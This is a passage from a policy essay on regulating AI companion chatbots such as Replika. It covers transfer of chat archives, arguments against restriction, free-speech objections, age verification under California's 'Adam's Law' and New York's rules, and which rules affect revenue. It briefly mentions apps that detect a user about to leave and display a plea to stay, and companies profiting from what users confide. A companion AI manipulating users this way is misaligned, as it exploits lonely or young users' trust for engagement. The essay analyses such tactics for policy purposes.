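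Blocking the transfer would also have hurt some users. A woman who has talked to the same character for two years may be appalled that a stranger can buy the conversations, and just as upset if the character forgets her. Asking each user for permission would deal with both problems, but most people who had stopped using the app would not reply, so the buyer would get a smaller archive.

### The case against restriction

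An adult who knows that Replika is software and thinks it is worth $70 a year is much like someone who buys romance novels. Governments don't usually stop people from spending money on imaginary company. One reply is that an app, unlike a novel, can detect when a user is about to leave and display a plea to stay. That is a good reason to restrict particular tactics, but a weaker one to restrict the product.

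In the trials described earlier, companions relieved loneliness on the day but showed little lasting benefit. Temporary relief may be enough for a housebound man of 80, as it is when he takes a painkiller. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance could also make a company so cautious that its chatbot turns away a teenager who has nobody else to talk to, although Adam's Law doesn't require that.

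Harari answers free speech objections by saying the right should be "reserved for humans, not bots". But the people who listen to a bot are human, and so are the people who design it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, ruling that the games were protected speech. A companion company could make a similar argument against the rules on flattery and romance. California could answer that it is regulating how a product interacts with a child, and Judge Conway's ruling leaves room for that answer.

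Protecting children also burdens adults. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong expect companies to rely largely on signals from phones and app stores, and say the alternatives for people who use a browser include face scans and identity documents. An adult might reasonably not want to show a passport before discussing a failing marriage. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

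### Which rules affect the money

Disclosure rules mostly change how products are labeled. They would hurt scammers badly if anyone could enforce them, but a companion app can display a notice once a day without changing its prices, what it remembers about users or how it talks to them.

The design rules for minors have more force. If a chatbot can't use past conversations, a child has less reason to stay with it. California can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, about what a $9.99 monthly subscription brings in over 42 years.

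Many companies will presumably respond by excluding children, since they would then have to do little more than check ages and explain how they do it. They would lose some future customers but not much current income. Character.AI's subscription revenue held up after it ended open-ended chats for minors. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which suggests that it doesn't expect the law to hurt its business much either.

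Liability is the measure most likely to matter for adults, because it makes a harmful design expensive even when users know they are talking to an AI. If people could take a chatbot's memory to a rival, companies couldn't charge them as much to stay. European data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of data they have provided, which should include their own messages but perhaps not the profile a company has built from them. Extending California's rules on children's chats to adults would do the most to limit the sale of influence, because companies couldn't target ads using what people confide.

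Those rules also favour the attention business, because they still let companies sell children's attention but block some of the most direct ways to profit from their trust. A company may show a child a labelled ad for hiking boots because the child has just mentioned wanting some, but it can't target ads using personal things the child has told it. California restricts the attention economy separately. Lecher reports that social networks must either stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or bar them entirely.
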